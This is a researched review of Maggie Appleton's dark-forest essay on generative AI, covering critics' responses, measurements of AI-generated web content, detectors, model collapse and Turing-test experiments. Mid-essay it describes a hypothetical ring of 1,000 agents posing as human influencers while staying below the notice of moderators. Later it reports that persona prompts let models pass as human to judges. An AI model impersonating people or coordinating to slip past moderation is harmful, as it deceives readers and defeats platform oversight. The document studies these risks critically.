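# Maggie Appleton's "The Expanding Dark Forest and Generative AI"

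## What the essay and talk argue, and how readers received them

The designer Maggie Appleton published "The Expanding Dark Forest and Generative AI" as an essay in January 2023, some weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and later gave it as a conference talk. She predicts that language models will fill the public web with generated writing, until people can no longer assume that the authors they read there are human. A language model is a program that learns patterns from a huge body of text and then writes by repeatedly predicting a likely next word.

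Appleton studied cultural anthropology before she went into technology. In *Leaving Elicit*, she recounts joining Ought, a small AI research lab, in mid-2022 as its only designer. She stayed for two years while the lab became Elicit, whose tools help academics and governments work through scientific literature. She was therefore building products on language models while warning about them, as she tells her audience at the start of the talk.

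Her website now carries the essay under a shorter title, *The Dark Forest and Generative AI*, while the talk keeps the longer one. Appleton (2023) first gave the talk in Toronto in April 2023 and revised it for Sydney that October, Brighton that November, Düsseldorf in May 2024 and Brighton again in November 2024. The transcript on her site combines several of these versions. In one passage she says a paper from April 2023 came out "just over two weeks ago", and in others she discusses Sora, the video model that OpenAI first showed in 2024, and a Stanford study from March 2024. Readers therefore cannot be sure when she made a given remark about what models are unable to do.

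### The ideas behind the title

The dark forest metaphor comes from science fiction, where the Chinese novelist Liu Cixin used it to answer the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why a universe with room for so much life seems so silent. Liu pictures each civilization as an armed hunter creeping through a forest at night. A hunter who finds another living thing shoots it, so the survivors keep quiet.

Yancey Strickler, a co-founder of the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, applied the image to the internet. In *The Dark Forest Theory of the Internet*, an essay he first emailed to 500 people, Strickler (2019) argues that advertising, tracking, trolling and hype were driving people off the open internet and into newsletters, podcasts, Slack channels and invite-only message boards, where conversation isn't indexed by search engines or gamified. He first calls the whole internet a dark forest, but for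 most of the essay he uses the term for these refuges. He was making this move himself but was uneasy about it. Towards the end, he compares people like himself with the hippies of the 1970s, who turned to self-improvement while their opponents took control of society, and he warns that those who leave the big platforms give up the audience there to whoever stays.

Venkatesh Rao, who writes the blog Ribbonfarm, replied within a week with *The Extended Internet Universe*, which named the refuges the "cozyweb" and described how they work. People there cut and paste text, images and screenshots from one live conversation to another, whereas users of the public web click links on pages that publishers maintain. The cozyweb's material is hard to search and decays quickly, and a gatekeeper decides who comes in. Rao thought people's reasons for going there ranged from simply liking small groups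 to fear.

A few days later, Appleton combined the two ideas in a drawing for *The Dark Forest and the Cozy Web*, with predators above ground and burrows below. She reversed Strickler's use of the term "dark forest", applying it to the dangerous public web of advertisers, tracking bots, clickbait writers, attention-hungry influencers and trolls. The cozy web is where people hide from them. Both she and Strickler also left out a feature of Liu's story, in which all the hunters are prey to one another. On Appleton's map, the predators and the people in hiding are separate groups.

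The essay also draws on the dead internet theory. Rogelberg (2025), in *Reddit cofounder Alexis Ohanian says ‘so much of the internet is dead’*, traces it to a 2021 post on the Agora Road forum by a user called IlluminatiPirate. The full theory is that bots and automated content have displaced most human activity online, and that governments or corporations arranged this to control people. The Atlantic's *The ‘Dead-Internet Theory’ Is Wrong but Feels True* brought it to a wider public. Appleton, who credits the theory to the message board 4chan, keeps only a mild form of the first claim. She writes that most people already accept that bots overrun the web, and she expects a change of scale. Technology executives have since taken up that mild form. Rogelberg reports that in September 2025 OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that he had never taken the theory "that seriously" but now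 saw many Twitter accounts run by language models. Altman has a commercial interest in the matter because he helped to found a company that sells proof of humanity.

### The argument, step by step

Appleton's argument starts from the low cost of generated articles, since a model doesn't have to research, read, think or sleep as a human writer does. She reasons that marketers and search-engine specialists will therefore publish as many as they can, and that generated text will swamp the places where strangers used to find one another.

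Appleton expects filters to deal with the crudest AI-generated content after a few years of catching up. She worries more about agents, which are language models that pursue a goal over many steps. An agent reviews the information it has, chooses an action such as searching the web, running code or posting to an account, checks the result, and repeats the process until it has finished. To show how lifelike agents can be, she cites an experiment by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, who put agents with long-term memories into a game like The Sims. The characters cooked breakfast, formed opinions of one another and planned a Valentine's Day party.

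Appleton illustrates this part of the talk with two invented cases. In the first, Nigel has written a book called "Why Nepotism is Great" and gives an agent access to all his accounts. It posts a steady stream of tweets, sends a weekly newsletter for six months, produces a 24-part YouTube series and records podcast episodes in his voice, all at a rate a busy person could just about manage. In the second, the Genetic Guardians, a lobby group that favours gene editing, run 1,000 agents. Each poses as a separate influencer with a website and a consistent character, and they invite one another onto their podcasts. A moderator would see a normal amount of activity on any single account and could notice something strange only by looking at the whole ring. Appleton called the scheme almost feasible and said she would not be surprised if someone were already running one, but she gave no real example.

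Appleton thinks readers will assume that a writer is a machine until the writer shows otherwise. She calls this the reverse Turing test, after Alan Turing's original, in which a computer passes if it plausibly seems human in a text conversation. She predicts that people will respond by writing in ways that models cannot yet match, registering with a body that certifies them as human, and meeting face to face. In the talk, she adds that everyone will have a personal model to filter the web, and that browsing without one will come to seem as odd as browsing the dark web does now.

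Evidence for one of these steps does little to support the next, because each can happen without the one that follows. Generated text could fill the web without making readers suspicious, if they failed to notice it or did not mind. Readers could also grow suspicious and still refuse to have a stranger certify them.

### Does it matter who wrote it?

Appleton grants that models are often more accurate than people on well-documented facts and that they write better than many people. She then asks why more of their writing should harm the web, and answers that generated text differs from human text in its connection to reality, its social context and its potential for relationships.

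When Appleton says that people have a connection to reality, she means that they compare what they read with what they have seen and felt, and then write their own accounts. A model has only the records people left and no way to check them. She specifies in the essay that the model behind ChatGPT had no information about events after 2021, could not consult outside sources, and could not see or hear.

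Much of that described the models of early 2023 and is now out of date. Models can now search the web, read current news, and take photographs and sound as input. Appleton herself gives a counterexample earlier in the talk, when she explains that a model connected to tools can search the web and query databases, which she says makes up for its inaccuracy and lack of information about recent events. A narrower point still holds. A model can look up what diners have written about a restaurant, but it has not eaten there, so a reader who wants a first-hand account still needs a person. Yet plenty of human writing was never first-hand either, as Appleton's own slides of listicles and recycled productivity advice show. Her distinction separates first-hand from second-hand writing better than it separates people from machines.

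On social context, Appleton argues that every speaker talks from some position and adjusts to the listener, while a model has no fixed identity and writes as whatever character the prompt calls for. Its default outlook is still that of Western people who wrote a great deal online, because its training text comes mainly from the English-speaking web. Mass-producing text from that outlook pushes smaller languages and cultures further to the margins, which she, as an anthropologist, finds "exceptionally tragic".

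Appleton's own Genetic Guardians weaken the part of her argument about identity, since each of those agents keeps a consistent persona across several platforms. The part about narrowness is stronger, because a more capable model may still draw on the same lopsided record, though Appleton allows that better data could help. A million articles from a handful of models may also vary less than a million articles by different people, even though those people have limited outlooks and the human web was lopsided too. Researchers would have to measure whether generated text reduces variety, and by how much. Appleton offers no measurements.

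Her remaining reason is that reading can lead to a relationship. Someone who likes a stranger's post can reply, write to the author, meet for coffee and become friends. Appleton has made many friends and found jobs this way, and she suggests that such connections may be the whole point of writing on the web. A generated post has no author to meet, however well the model writes and whatever tools it has. If anything, the loss grows as models improve, because readers could at least recognize clumsy text and avoid it.

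The argument doesn't apply to the whole web, though. People don't read a bus timetable to connect with its author, and Appleton says that generated content is a problem only for people who want the web for human connection and for building knowledge together. Nigel is a harder case because he is a real person whom the reader could meet, but he wrote none of the posts that brought the reader to him.

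### Advice to the people who build the tools

Appleton gave the talk mostly to designers and developers, and she ends it with advice for them. She tells them that the damage comes from "product decisions", not from generative AI itself. Her example is Blaze, a writing tool for marketers. She typed in "why plant-based meat is morally wrong", a view she does not hold, and got back 700 words ready to publish. Blaze had no step for checking facts or thinking about the argument. She says "please god, stop" to people who build tools like this.

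To everyone else Appleton offers three principles:

- Protect human agency. A person should supervise the system closely, in short rounds, and the agent should have limited power. She concedes that this is slower and that nobody knows how much control is too much to give away.
- Treat models as reasoning engines and not as sources of truth. The builder starts from a collection that people already trust, such as published papers or their own notes, and sets small models to narrow jobs whose results a person can check, like summarising or finding contradictions.
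- Augment people's abilities instead of replacing them. Models search and sort at great scale, and people check claims against the physical world and read the social situation.

The advice to work from a trusted collection closely matches what Elicit sold, so it is practical but also suits Elicit's interests. The advice to augment has the same weakness as her point about reality, because it relies on a list of what models did badly at the time, including long-term memory. A larger problem is that such principles bind only the people who want to follow them. They would improve a tool like Blaze but would not stop the Genetic Guardians, who could build their ring with any capable general-purpose model. Bad product design therefore explains the flood of dull LinkedIn posts much better than it explains deliberate deception.

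### Readers' responses

The first readers to respond in public were mostly people who, like Appleton, keep their own websites, and they liked the essay. The blogger Jeremy Cherfas found it "very persuasive" and greeted the prospect of proving one's humanity in person with "Bring it on." At Airbag Industries, a blogger who had worked on AI projects at IBM answered Appleton's remark that perhaps only she was unprepared with "No, Maggie, you're right." That post is gloomier than the essay, since its author feared that convincing fakes would inflame friends and relatives whom human trolls already fool. Ben Werdmuller posted a link and a quotation without comment, which is a recommendation at most. An instructor who had assigned Strickler's theory and Appleton's earlier writing on it for the last week of a course also recommended the new essay to students. None of these readers tested Appleton's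 prediction. They recognised the feeling she described, which they had the most reason to share because they all write online for pleasure.

Strickler treated the essay as one of the core texts of his own theory. In *The Dark Forest Collection*, published on his platform Metalabel, he called it "excellent" and proposed a joint reissue of the dark forest texts. The resulting book, Metalabel's *The Dark Forest Anthology of the Internet* (2024), includes Appleton's cozy web note and "The Expanding Dark Forest and Generative AI". In Hyperallergic's *How to Navigate Through the Wilderness of the Internet in 2024* (2024), the reviewer named the AI essay among the texts that stood out but complained that the jargon in much of the book was "simply painful to read".

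### Kissane's objections

Erin Kissane, who writes about social networks on the site wrecka.ge, was much more critical of the idea. Kissane's essay was out by 6 December 2024, when Conffab carried it as *Against the Dark Forest* (2024). It criticizes dark forest writing in general, but treats Appleton more favorably than Strickler. Kissane thinks Appleton had more to work with because Appleton made the forest the dangerous place instead of the refuge. Kissane calls the AI essay "especially good" because it deals "without hype or theology" with the damage that people using generative AI will do to the public internet, and with how little anyone has to stop them.

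Kissane's first objection is that the dark forest picture leaves out the people who suffer most. Dark forest writers focus on harm to reputation, mood and productivity, which are the worries of people with established careers in American technology. Kissane cites the United Nations' finding that Facebook contributed to ethnic cleansing in Myanmar. She also notes that more than 90% of Facebook's users lived outside the United States and Canada, yet the company gave them 13% of its moderation resources. On Twitter, Amnesty International found, Black women were 84% more likely than white women to receive abusive or otherwise problematic messages. A private group chat is a remedy for the technology workers' worries but does little for the people in these other cases.

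Appleton only partly answers this. She worries about cultures that leave few written traces, and she lists disabled people, carers, and those in remote places as people who could not easily move their lives offline. But these are people the remedy would exclude. The essay and talk hardly mention people the public web has already harmed, beyond the victims of online pile-ons.

Kissane also objects that the forest metaphor leaves out the platforms' owners. Predators occur naturally in a forest, but a few companies chose to build systems that reward mobs and propagandists, and then chose not to rebuild them when the harm became plain. Kissane adds that ordinary users do some of the hunting, restoring a part of Liu's story that Strickler and Appleton had dropped. In this view, platforms are legal and financial constructions that governments can restrain or people can replace.

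Appleton is closer to her critic on this subject than the critique suggests. Like the critic, she argues, in her claim about product decisions, that people made the danger and could make something else. But she directs this argument at a different industry. In the talk, she holds the makers of text generators responsible and says almost nothing about the companies whose feeds and search rankings determine whether anyone sees the text.

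Kissane thinks the picture's most dangerous flaw is that it makes retreat look like the only sensible course. Retreat suits people who already have a reputation, money and friends in their field. A young or unknown writer still has to find readers somewhere, and people in a disaster have to find help from strangers. Kissane was almost entirely offline in 2019 but came back because of the events of 2020. Kissane sees the choice for technologists as whether to build safer public places, modeled on a real forest with many sheltered, connected spots.

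This reading goes too far about Appleton's attitude. She urges people to publish what they know in public, and she ends the essay by saying that the turn to in-person life "still feels like a loss." Strickler also had doubts about retreat from the start. But the reading is fair about Appleton's remedies. In each of the five, an individual proves something, registers somewhere or goes to meet somebody, and none of them would make the public web a better place to stay.

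Hiding can also have benefits. In October 2025 Strickler returned to the theory in a post called "The internet is dying on the outside but growing on the inside". He admitted that he writes as a white man whom the system usually includes, and he pointed to an exhibition at Wesleyan University whose co-curator presents concealment as a source of agency for Black people. Someone whom a government is watching may need a closed group to speak at all. Strickler is also developing software for private groups, so he has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

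Rao has since questioned AI's role in the retreat from the public web. *Dead Forest Theory*, an undated essay by Rao that carries a notice of AI assistance, argues that private communities have grown so absorbed in their own histories that outsiders can no longer follow them, and that the public web is becoming the empty space between them. Rao blames search, recommendation systems, surveillance and political combat for emptying it, and says language models came late and recycled what was left. "AI did not produce this transition," Rao writes. The essay relies on an extended comparison with black holes and gives no data. But Rao is right about the order of events, since Strickler and Rao were both describing the retreat in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT. The growth of private groups since 2023 is therefore weak evidence for Appleton's argument. She added to the older theory a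 forecast about the volume of generated text and the doubt it would create about who is real.

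## Measurements of how much of the web is AI-generated

Appleton predicts that her audience will soon "drown in a sea of informational garbage", which will make good work hard to find until filters catch up in a few years. A rise in generated text would confirm only part of this forecast, since the web could fill up with pages that nobody visits.

Appleton argues that generating large amounts of web content would be cheap. She puts the price of ChatGPT at $0.002 per 1,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and concludes that 100 articles of 1,000 words would cost two cents. That is too low by a factor of ten or more. The 100,000 words would cost 20 cents if each word were one token, as she assumes, or about 27 cents at the English average of about one and a third tokens per word. Her point still holds, because each article would cost only about a quarter of a cent.

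Appleton cited two signs that AI-generated text had begun to flood the web. Careless spammers had left the phrase "as an AI language model" in Amazon reviews and LinkedIn posts, and NewsGuard had reported on 49 AI-generated news sites. These examples showed that people were publishing such text, but not how much of the web it made up. Estimating that share requires a representative sample of pages and a way to tell which ones a model wrote.

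### How detectors work

A detector is software that estimates, from patterns in a text, whether a language model wrote it. The company Pangram trains its detectors on labelled examples to sort texts as human, AI-edited or AI-generated. Binoculars, an open-source detector, needs no labelled examples. It uses two language models to measure how unpredictable each word is, given the words before it, and then adjusts for how unpredictable each model's choices are to the other in the same passage. Generated text tends to score low because language models usually produce likely words.

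Every detector makes two kinds of error. A false positive is human writing that it flags as generated, and a false negative is generated writing that it misses. False positives do the most damage when generated text is rare. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) gives the example of a web where 5% of sites are generated. Suppose a detector catches all of these but also flags 1% of the human sites. In every 1,000 sites, it will flag 50 generated ones and nearly 10 human ones, so about a sixth of its flags will be wrong.

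Researchers who want only the overall share can correct for such errors if they know how common they are. Let f be the share of pages that the detector flags, a the share of human pages it flags by mistake, and s the share of generated pages it catches. The true share of generated pages, p, is then:

p = (f − a) / (s − a)

Finding a and s for the open web is the hard part. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) set Pangram's open model to flag 1% of the human texts in a test collection. At that setting, the model flagged 4.5% of real English pages from before 2022, when language models had written almost none of the web, and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language.

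### Four estimates

*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled English pages that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025. It aimed for 10,000 pages a month, took no more than one from any site, and ran the longest paragraph of each through a Pangram detector. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, drew 10,000 English pages from each of 49 snapshots by Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the public web about once a month. Visokay and colleagues also used Common Crawl, but took 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 snapshots and corrected for both kinds of error.

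All three teams counted text that a model had edited as well as text it had written. He and Govindan used a stricter definition, looking for English-language sites whose prose is mostly generated. They judged each site by running Binoculars on 15 of its pages.

| Study | Unit | Share of everything sampled | Share of new material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages, one per site | – | About 35% by mid-2025 |
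| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages | 10% in July 2026 | 35% of dated pages published since ChatGPT |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages with at least 500 characters of main text | 23.6% in August 2026 | – |
| He and Govindan | English sites with mostly generated prose | 7.3% of sites sampled from 2020 to July 2026 | 20.9% of sites first archived in early 2026 |

The two columns of results differ because the web still includes old pages. If three pages in ten date from after ChatGPT's release, and a model wrote or edited a third of those, then only one page in ten overall contains generated text. Headline writers who claim that AI writes a third of the web have usually confused the two measures. Pew Research Center's figure for new pages is also less reliable than its figure for all pages, because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and Pew warns that they are not a random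 subset.

The gap between Pew's 10% and Visokay and colleagues' 23.6% is harder to explain, since both figures describe all pages in the summer of 2026. The gap is wider if Visokay and colleagues' figure for pages written only in English, 32.8%, is used instead.

Pew doesn't correct its share of flagged pages for detector errors, but this omission explains little of the difference. Its detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, and Visokay and colleagues found that the same model caught 72% of the generated English text in a standard test collection. With those rates, the formula above raises Pew's 10% to only about 13%. For the corrected figure to reach 32.8%, the detector would have to miss more than 70% of generated pages.

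The choice of pages matters more. Visokay and colleagues dropped every page with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which removed about 42% of what Common Crawl had collected. If hardly any of the dropped pages contain generated text, including them would lower the estimate from 32.8% to about 19%. The team estimates that the detector would flag 13% to 19% of all English pages if they skipped extracting the main text. They write that this range "brackets" Pew's figure, but that figure, 10%, is below the range. The two teams also used different cut-off scores for flagging a page, which may explain the remaining difference. The estimate that leaves out near-empty pages is more relevant to someone interested in articles, as Appleton is.

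The estimate is also less certain than its narrow margin of error (22.9% to 24.4%) suggests. Visokay and colleagues assume that their detectors' error rates changed once, after 2021, and then stayed constant. Most variants of their model gave estimates between 22% and 24%. But when they let the false-positive rate drift gradually in a small trial, the estimate for the latest pages ranged from 9% to 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed.

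The first three studies all rely on Pangram, so they check one another less well than they seem to. Visokay and colleagues added Binoculars as a second detector, but it was nearly useless on their web pages. A study by He and Govindan provides a more independent check. They ran Binoculars on many pages of each site so that its mistakes would average out, and wrongly flagged only 0.12% of human sites in their tests. They too found a steep rise in the AI-generated share of new sites, from 2.0% in late 2022 to 25.0% in the first half of 2025.

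The later dip to 20.9% may not be real. In September 2026 He and Govindan generated 67 new sites with the website builder Wix, and their method detected none of them, although it had detected nearly all of the Wix sites they made in 2025. Their recent figures are therefore minimums.

Appleton was right that the volume of AI-generated content on the web would grow, though the direction of change is much clearer than the exact level. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the overall AI-generated share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that.

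### Whether generated text drowns out other work

Visokay and colleagues sorted sites by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the other sites that link to them. On the highest-ranked sites, which include WordPress.org, Wikimedia and the European Union's site, 11.6% of pages contained generated text. The share was 27.5% on the lowest-ranked sites, which include those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. The difference hardly changed when they compared pages of similar language, length and domain type. Nearly four-fifths of the growth since 2021 came from the two lowest-ranked groups.

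AI-generated text has grown mostly in parts of the web that few links lead to, which is evidence against the claim that it is drowning out human writing. This is less reassuring for Appleton, because personal websites are also in the least-linked group. He and Govindan found that few personal websites are mostly AI-generated, but readers looking for them now have to search among a growing number of small-business pages that are mostly AI-generated.

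Search results give a more direct test, since many readers arrive through them. Between February and August 2025, He and Govindan searched Bing for the titles of 10,000 random wikiHow articles. Of the 18,169 sites in the results that they could classify, 13.6% were mostly AI-generated. At least one such site appeared in the top 20 results for 63.5% of the queries, and in the top 10 for 43.8%. People searching for instructions therefore encounter generated sites routinely, though these were a minority of the sites classified.

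Neither study recorded what people read, and people may skip a search result that looks like filler. The queries covered one search engine and one type of question. Common Crawl misses pages behind logins and much of social media, and Visokay and colleagues left out short texts such as individual posts and reviews. Appleton expected AI-generated content to flood Twitter, Facebook and LinkedIn as well as Google, but these measurements can't test her forecast for the social networks.

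The evidence on motive fits her account well. He and Govindan found a clear financial incentive behind 79.6% of the mostly generated sites in their Common Crawl sample, against 59.9% of the others. Generated sites were less likely to offer subscriptions or newsletters, and seemed to make their money from single visits rather than returning readers. The low cost of generating text also seems to have led sites to publish more. Among established sites in the Bing results, those that had switched to generated text added pages 2.3 times as fast after ChatGPT's release as before, according to Internet Archive records, while the other sites added pages more slowly than before.

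Some of these sites resemble Appleton's invented cases. One site on employee benefits kept the same author name while its posts became shorter and more formulaic, as Nigel's might. A group of 18 sites on subjects such as recipes and home life most closely resembles the Genetic Guardians. Each site credits all its articles to a single made-up author with a generated portrait and a bland biography. Together, the sites have published more than 290,000 posts.

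The 18 sites only partly resemble the Guardians. Their owner apparently wanted advertising income, whereas the Guardians wanted to change minds, and the fake authors did not pose as members of a community. The owner was also careless. Each site carried at least 8,000 posts, far more than one person could write, and the researchers connected the sites because all 18 sent their advertising revenue to the same account. A ring that posted at a human pace, as Appleton's agents do, would be much harder to find by this method.

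### Whether filters have caught up

Two years after Appleton's first talk, Bing was doing little to lower the rankings of AI-generated sites. Many appeared in its results, where He and Govindan found that their median position was 12th, compared with 11th for other sites. These positions don't account for sites Bing had removed altogether, so its filters may have been doing more than the rankings suggest.

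Pangram's commercial detector recognised all 67 of the new Wix sites that Binoculars had missed, but He and Govindan calculated that running it on 100,000 sites would cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. A search company could build its own detector for less, but would have to keep updating it, because models released in 2026 had already made a 2025 method unreliable. The estimate of "a few years" to catch up assumes that the generators will eventually stop changing.

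Appleton expects readers to use personal models built into browsers or operating systems to spot generated content, check claims, trace sources and suggest things to read. She warns that careless design would give "a whole new meaning to filter bubbles".

Models do now stand between many readers and the web, though not in the way the forecast described. Pew Research Center followed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. Its report, *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (2025), found that around six in ten visited a search page with an AI-generated summary that month. The search company controls that summary, which appears whether or not the reader asked for it. The summary condenses web pages without indicating which ones a person wrote. The finding is weak support for a forecast about filters that work on the reader's behalf.

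### Sameness and falsehood

Appleton fears that the web will become more uniform and less tied to reality. Dolezal and colleagues tested versions of both ideas. They used a model to turn each page into a list of numbers, with similar lists for pages about similar things, and measured how closely pairs of lists matched. A score of 1 means a perfect match. Generated or AI-assisted pages averaged 0.0701, 33% higher than the 0.0526 for other pages. Both scores are low, as expected for pages picked at random, so the generated pages were still mostly about different things. The two groups differed far more in tone, with generated or AI-assisted pages averaging 0.70 for positive sentiment and other pages 0.34.

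Part of this may come from the kind of site that uses generated text. He and Govindan found that such sites are more often commercial, and businesses selling similar services would probably sound alike and cheerful whoever wrote their pages. A fairer test would compare generated and human-written pages of the same type.

Dolezal and colleagues also checked whether each quality rose and fell with the monthly share of generated text. Similarity of meaning (a correlation of 0.47) and positive tone (0.56) both did. They found no significant link with false statements or similarity of style, although 75% of the Americans they surveyed believed that falsehoods were increasing and 83% that individual styles were disappearing.

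This method can produce misleading correlations and miss real effects. The share of generated text climbed through almost the whole period, so anything else that changed steadily over those years would correlate with it, whether or not one caused the other. The test for falsehood was also small. Fifty fact-checkers looked at five articles each, with some overlap, which leaves fewer than eight articles for each of the 33 months. The result is a reason to doubt that generated text has caused a very large rise in falsehood, but a sample that size could easily miss a moderate one.

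The finding on style also needs care, because Dolezal and colleagues measured it by counting the three-letter sequences that pages had in common, which could miss a shared tone of voice. In Pew's data, by contrast, Bestvater and colleagues found signs of a shared style. On pages published since ChatGPT's release, em dashes were about twice as common in 2026 as in early 2023, and phrases like "it's not just X, it's Y" were nearly three times as common. These habits are spreading, whether through writers or their software, even if the overall mix of letters has not changed much.

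### Models trained on generated text

Appleton also worries about the next generation of models. Developers train them on text from the web, and she thinks that text will lose its already weak connection to real experience as more of it comes from earlier models.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues named this fear "model collapse" in a 2023 preprint and published their result in *Nature* in 2024. *LLM Web Dynamics* (Wang, 2025) describes it as a loss of information about the original data when developers repeatedly train a model mainly on its own output. Models reproduce common patterns more reliably than rare ones, so the rare ones become rarer with each round of training.

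*Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that adding generated text to the original human data, instead of replacing it, limits how far a model can drift. But it also cites a proof that training data that is as little as 0.1% generated text can stop a model from getting better with more data.

Experiments have mostly supported the milder view. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that one round of training on generated data need not make a model worse, though generated data in the style of textbooks produced signs of collapse. In *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025), models stayed within 3% of their normal performance when up to 20% of the training data was generated, and did 8% to 15% worse when the share exceeded 30%. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) found that mixing generated and human text worked better than using human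 text alone. The best share of generated data was about 12.5% for a model with 3 billion parameters and about 25% for one twice that size.

These thresholds can't be compared with the 23.6% of web pages that now contain generated text to judge how close model collapse is, because the experimenters produced their data for training, while generated text on the web comes from many different models and often exists to sell something. Developers also filter what they collect and can give more weight to the pages they trust. Dolezal and colleagues add that nobody yet knows whether collapse happens when models learn from one another's output as well as their own.

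These experiments give less reason to fear that models will stop working, but they measure test performance, whereas Appleton asked how anyone would know that a claim is true. A model could do well on every test and still repeat a claim that an earlier model made up and a few hundred websites copied.

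## Experiments on telling people from language models

Appleton's reverse Turing test is based on a three-player game that Alan Turing described in 1950. An interrogator sits in a separate room from a person and a machine and asks them questions to work out which is which (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Turing Test*). In Appleton's version, the person, rather than the machine, has to convince others that they are human.

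Turing's interrogator also has more information than someone reading a blog. The interrogator knows that exactly one of the two players is human, and can question both. The reader has only one text, has no rival text to compare it with, and does not know how many similar blogs come from a model.

### Proofs a writer can put on the page

Appleton's essay describes several ways of writing that models could not easily copy in early 2023, and her talk adds two more.

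| Proof | Why it should work | How long Appleton expected it to last |
|---|---|---|
| Place names, local knowledge and sensory detail | Models keep to generalities unless someone prompts them with care | No limit given |
| Recent events, obscure interests and friends who aren't famous | They are missing from the training data | She expected developers to keep updating the data |
| Original and critical thought | Generated text reads like a "B+ college essay" | "At least for now" |
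| Slang, memes and in-group jargon | People change them faster than models can learn them | No limit in the essay, short term in the talk |
| Less common languages, such as Welsh or Catalan | Models have less text to learn from | Short term |
| Work that mixes text with audio and video | Models could not yet produce all of it well | 6 to 12 months |

Of the ways to prove one is human, Appleton defended slang most confidently. She borrowed the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure's distinction between *langue*, the formal language of dictionaries and schools, and *parole*, the speech of everyday life. She argued that developers had frozen *langue* at one moment while people kept changing *parole*, and that "no language model will be able to keep up" with internet slang. In her later talk she was more cautious and suggested only jargon that models "won't know yet".

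Two of these proofs have already expired. Models can now look up recent events, and the period she gave mixed media ended by the end of 2025, even counting from the last version of the talk. Researchers have since tested several of the others, though mostly in conversation, where a judge can ask questions.

### Conversation

In March 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported 1,023 games much like the one Turing described. Each judge chatted by text with a person and a model for five minutes, then said which was the human. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play someone who used slang and knew internet culture, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time, compared with 36% without that persona.

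The real people in these games were also taking the reverse Turing test. Judges recognised them as human only 27% of the time when they were up against the slang-using persona, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

This badly weakens the advice on slang. The comparison doesn't isolate vocabulary, because the persona changed the model's whole manner, but it shows that a paragraph of instructions is enough to give an impostor a casual, online voice. Appleton noted that models could imitate a personal style with extensive prompting, and she treated the effort as an obstacle. Jones no longer does, and says in UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, "It's relatively easy to prompt these models to be indistinguishable from humans."

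Judges have done much better in other versions of the game. *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, 2025) set no time limit, and all but one of the participants identified the older GPT-4-Turbo. Five minutes may be too short for a fair test, but judges in the next experiment had more time and still did badly against a newer model.

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran the game in Finnish. They expected the model to fail because models are trained on far less Finnish than English, and spoken Finnish is quite different from formal written Finnish. In earlier games of the same type, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

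Each judge typed a question, saw one answer from another participant and one from ChatGPT 5.2, and chose the human. Judges had to do this at least three times before giving a final verdict, and games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. ChatGPT wrote its own persona prompt after the researchers described the experiment and asked for one. The prompt described a Finn aged 18 to 35 who types quickly on a phone and leaves some sentences unfinished.

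Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right (47%), 16 were wrong (44%) and 3 were undecided. The researchers summarised such results with an identification ratio:

ratio = (correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided)

A ratio of 1 means that every judge was right, and 0 is what guessing would produce. The final verdicts gave 0.03.

The judges decided mainly on language in 58 of the 178 question rounds, and the ratio for those rounds was −0.35, clearly worse than guessing. Sixteen judges treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, in a total of 23 rounds, and were right in only 2. In most of the other 21, the model had written the colloquial answer.

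Judges did slightly better, at 0.14, when they relied on signs of a personal self, such as memories, feelings and tastes. Looking for evidence of a body in a physical place made no difference, with a ratio of 0, but judges tried this in only 14 rounds. Probing for known weaknesses of language models worked best, at 0.29, although with 24 rounds that could still be luck.

The experiment is small, and its definition of passing favours the model. Segersven and Henttonen counted the model as passing if the judges' results did not differ significantly from guessing, which is easy to achieve with 36 games. Their figures are compatible with a true ratio from about −0.30 to 0.36, and at the top of that range judges would be right nearly two-thirds of the time. The researchers also disagreed at first about how to classify 39% of the rounds.

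The failure of colloquial language as a cue is harder to attribute to chance, but the set-up may explain part of it. Participants were 37 on average, and some may have written more formally than the young phone user the model was playing. Appleton's advice would face the same difficulty on the web, because many people don't use much slang and a model can use it whenever someone asks it to.

The result also weakens the case for writing in a less common language, though Welsh, which has far fewer speakers than Finnish, might still be harder for a model.

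Shared experience may be better proof that someone is human than shared vocabulary. In *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?* (Segersven and Arminen, 2025), the judges were rock climbers. The model could state climbing facts and use climbers' slang fluently, but it could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. This supports Appleton's hope for writing grounded in lived experience. But the climbers noticed that something was missing because they had been afraid on a rock face themselves. A reader who has never climbed would lack that advantage, a limit Appleton does not mention. A newer model might also do better.

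### Published writing

Readers of an article can't question its author, but they have more text to examine. In her talk, Appleton relied on a December 2022 study by Catherine Gao and colleagues, in which reviewers read both real abstracts from medical papers and abstracts that ChatGPT had generated in the style of five leading journals. The reviewers spotted 68% of the generated abstracts and mistook 14% of the real ones for generated text. Appleton thought the odds were "still in our favour" but expected them to worsen, since the study had used GPT-3.5.

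Most readers probably can't tell generated text from human writing. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) showed short news items to 1,054 people, who rated the human-written and generated items about equally likely to be human-written. The comparison is weak because only about 2% of the items were human-written.

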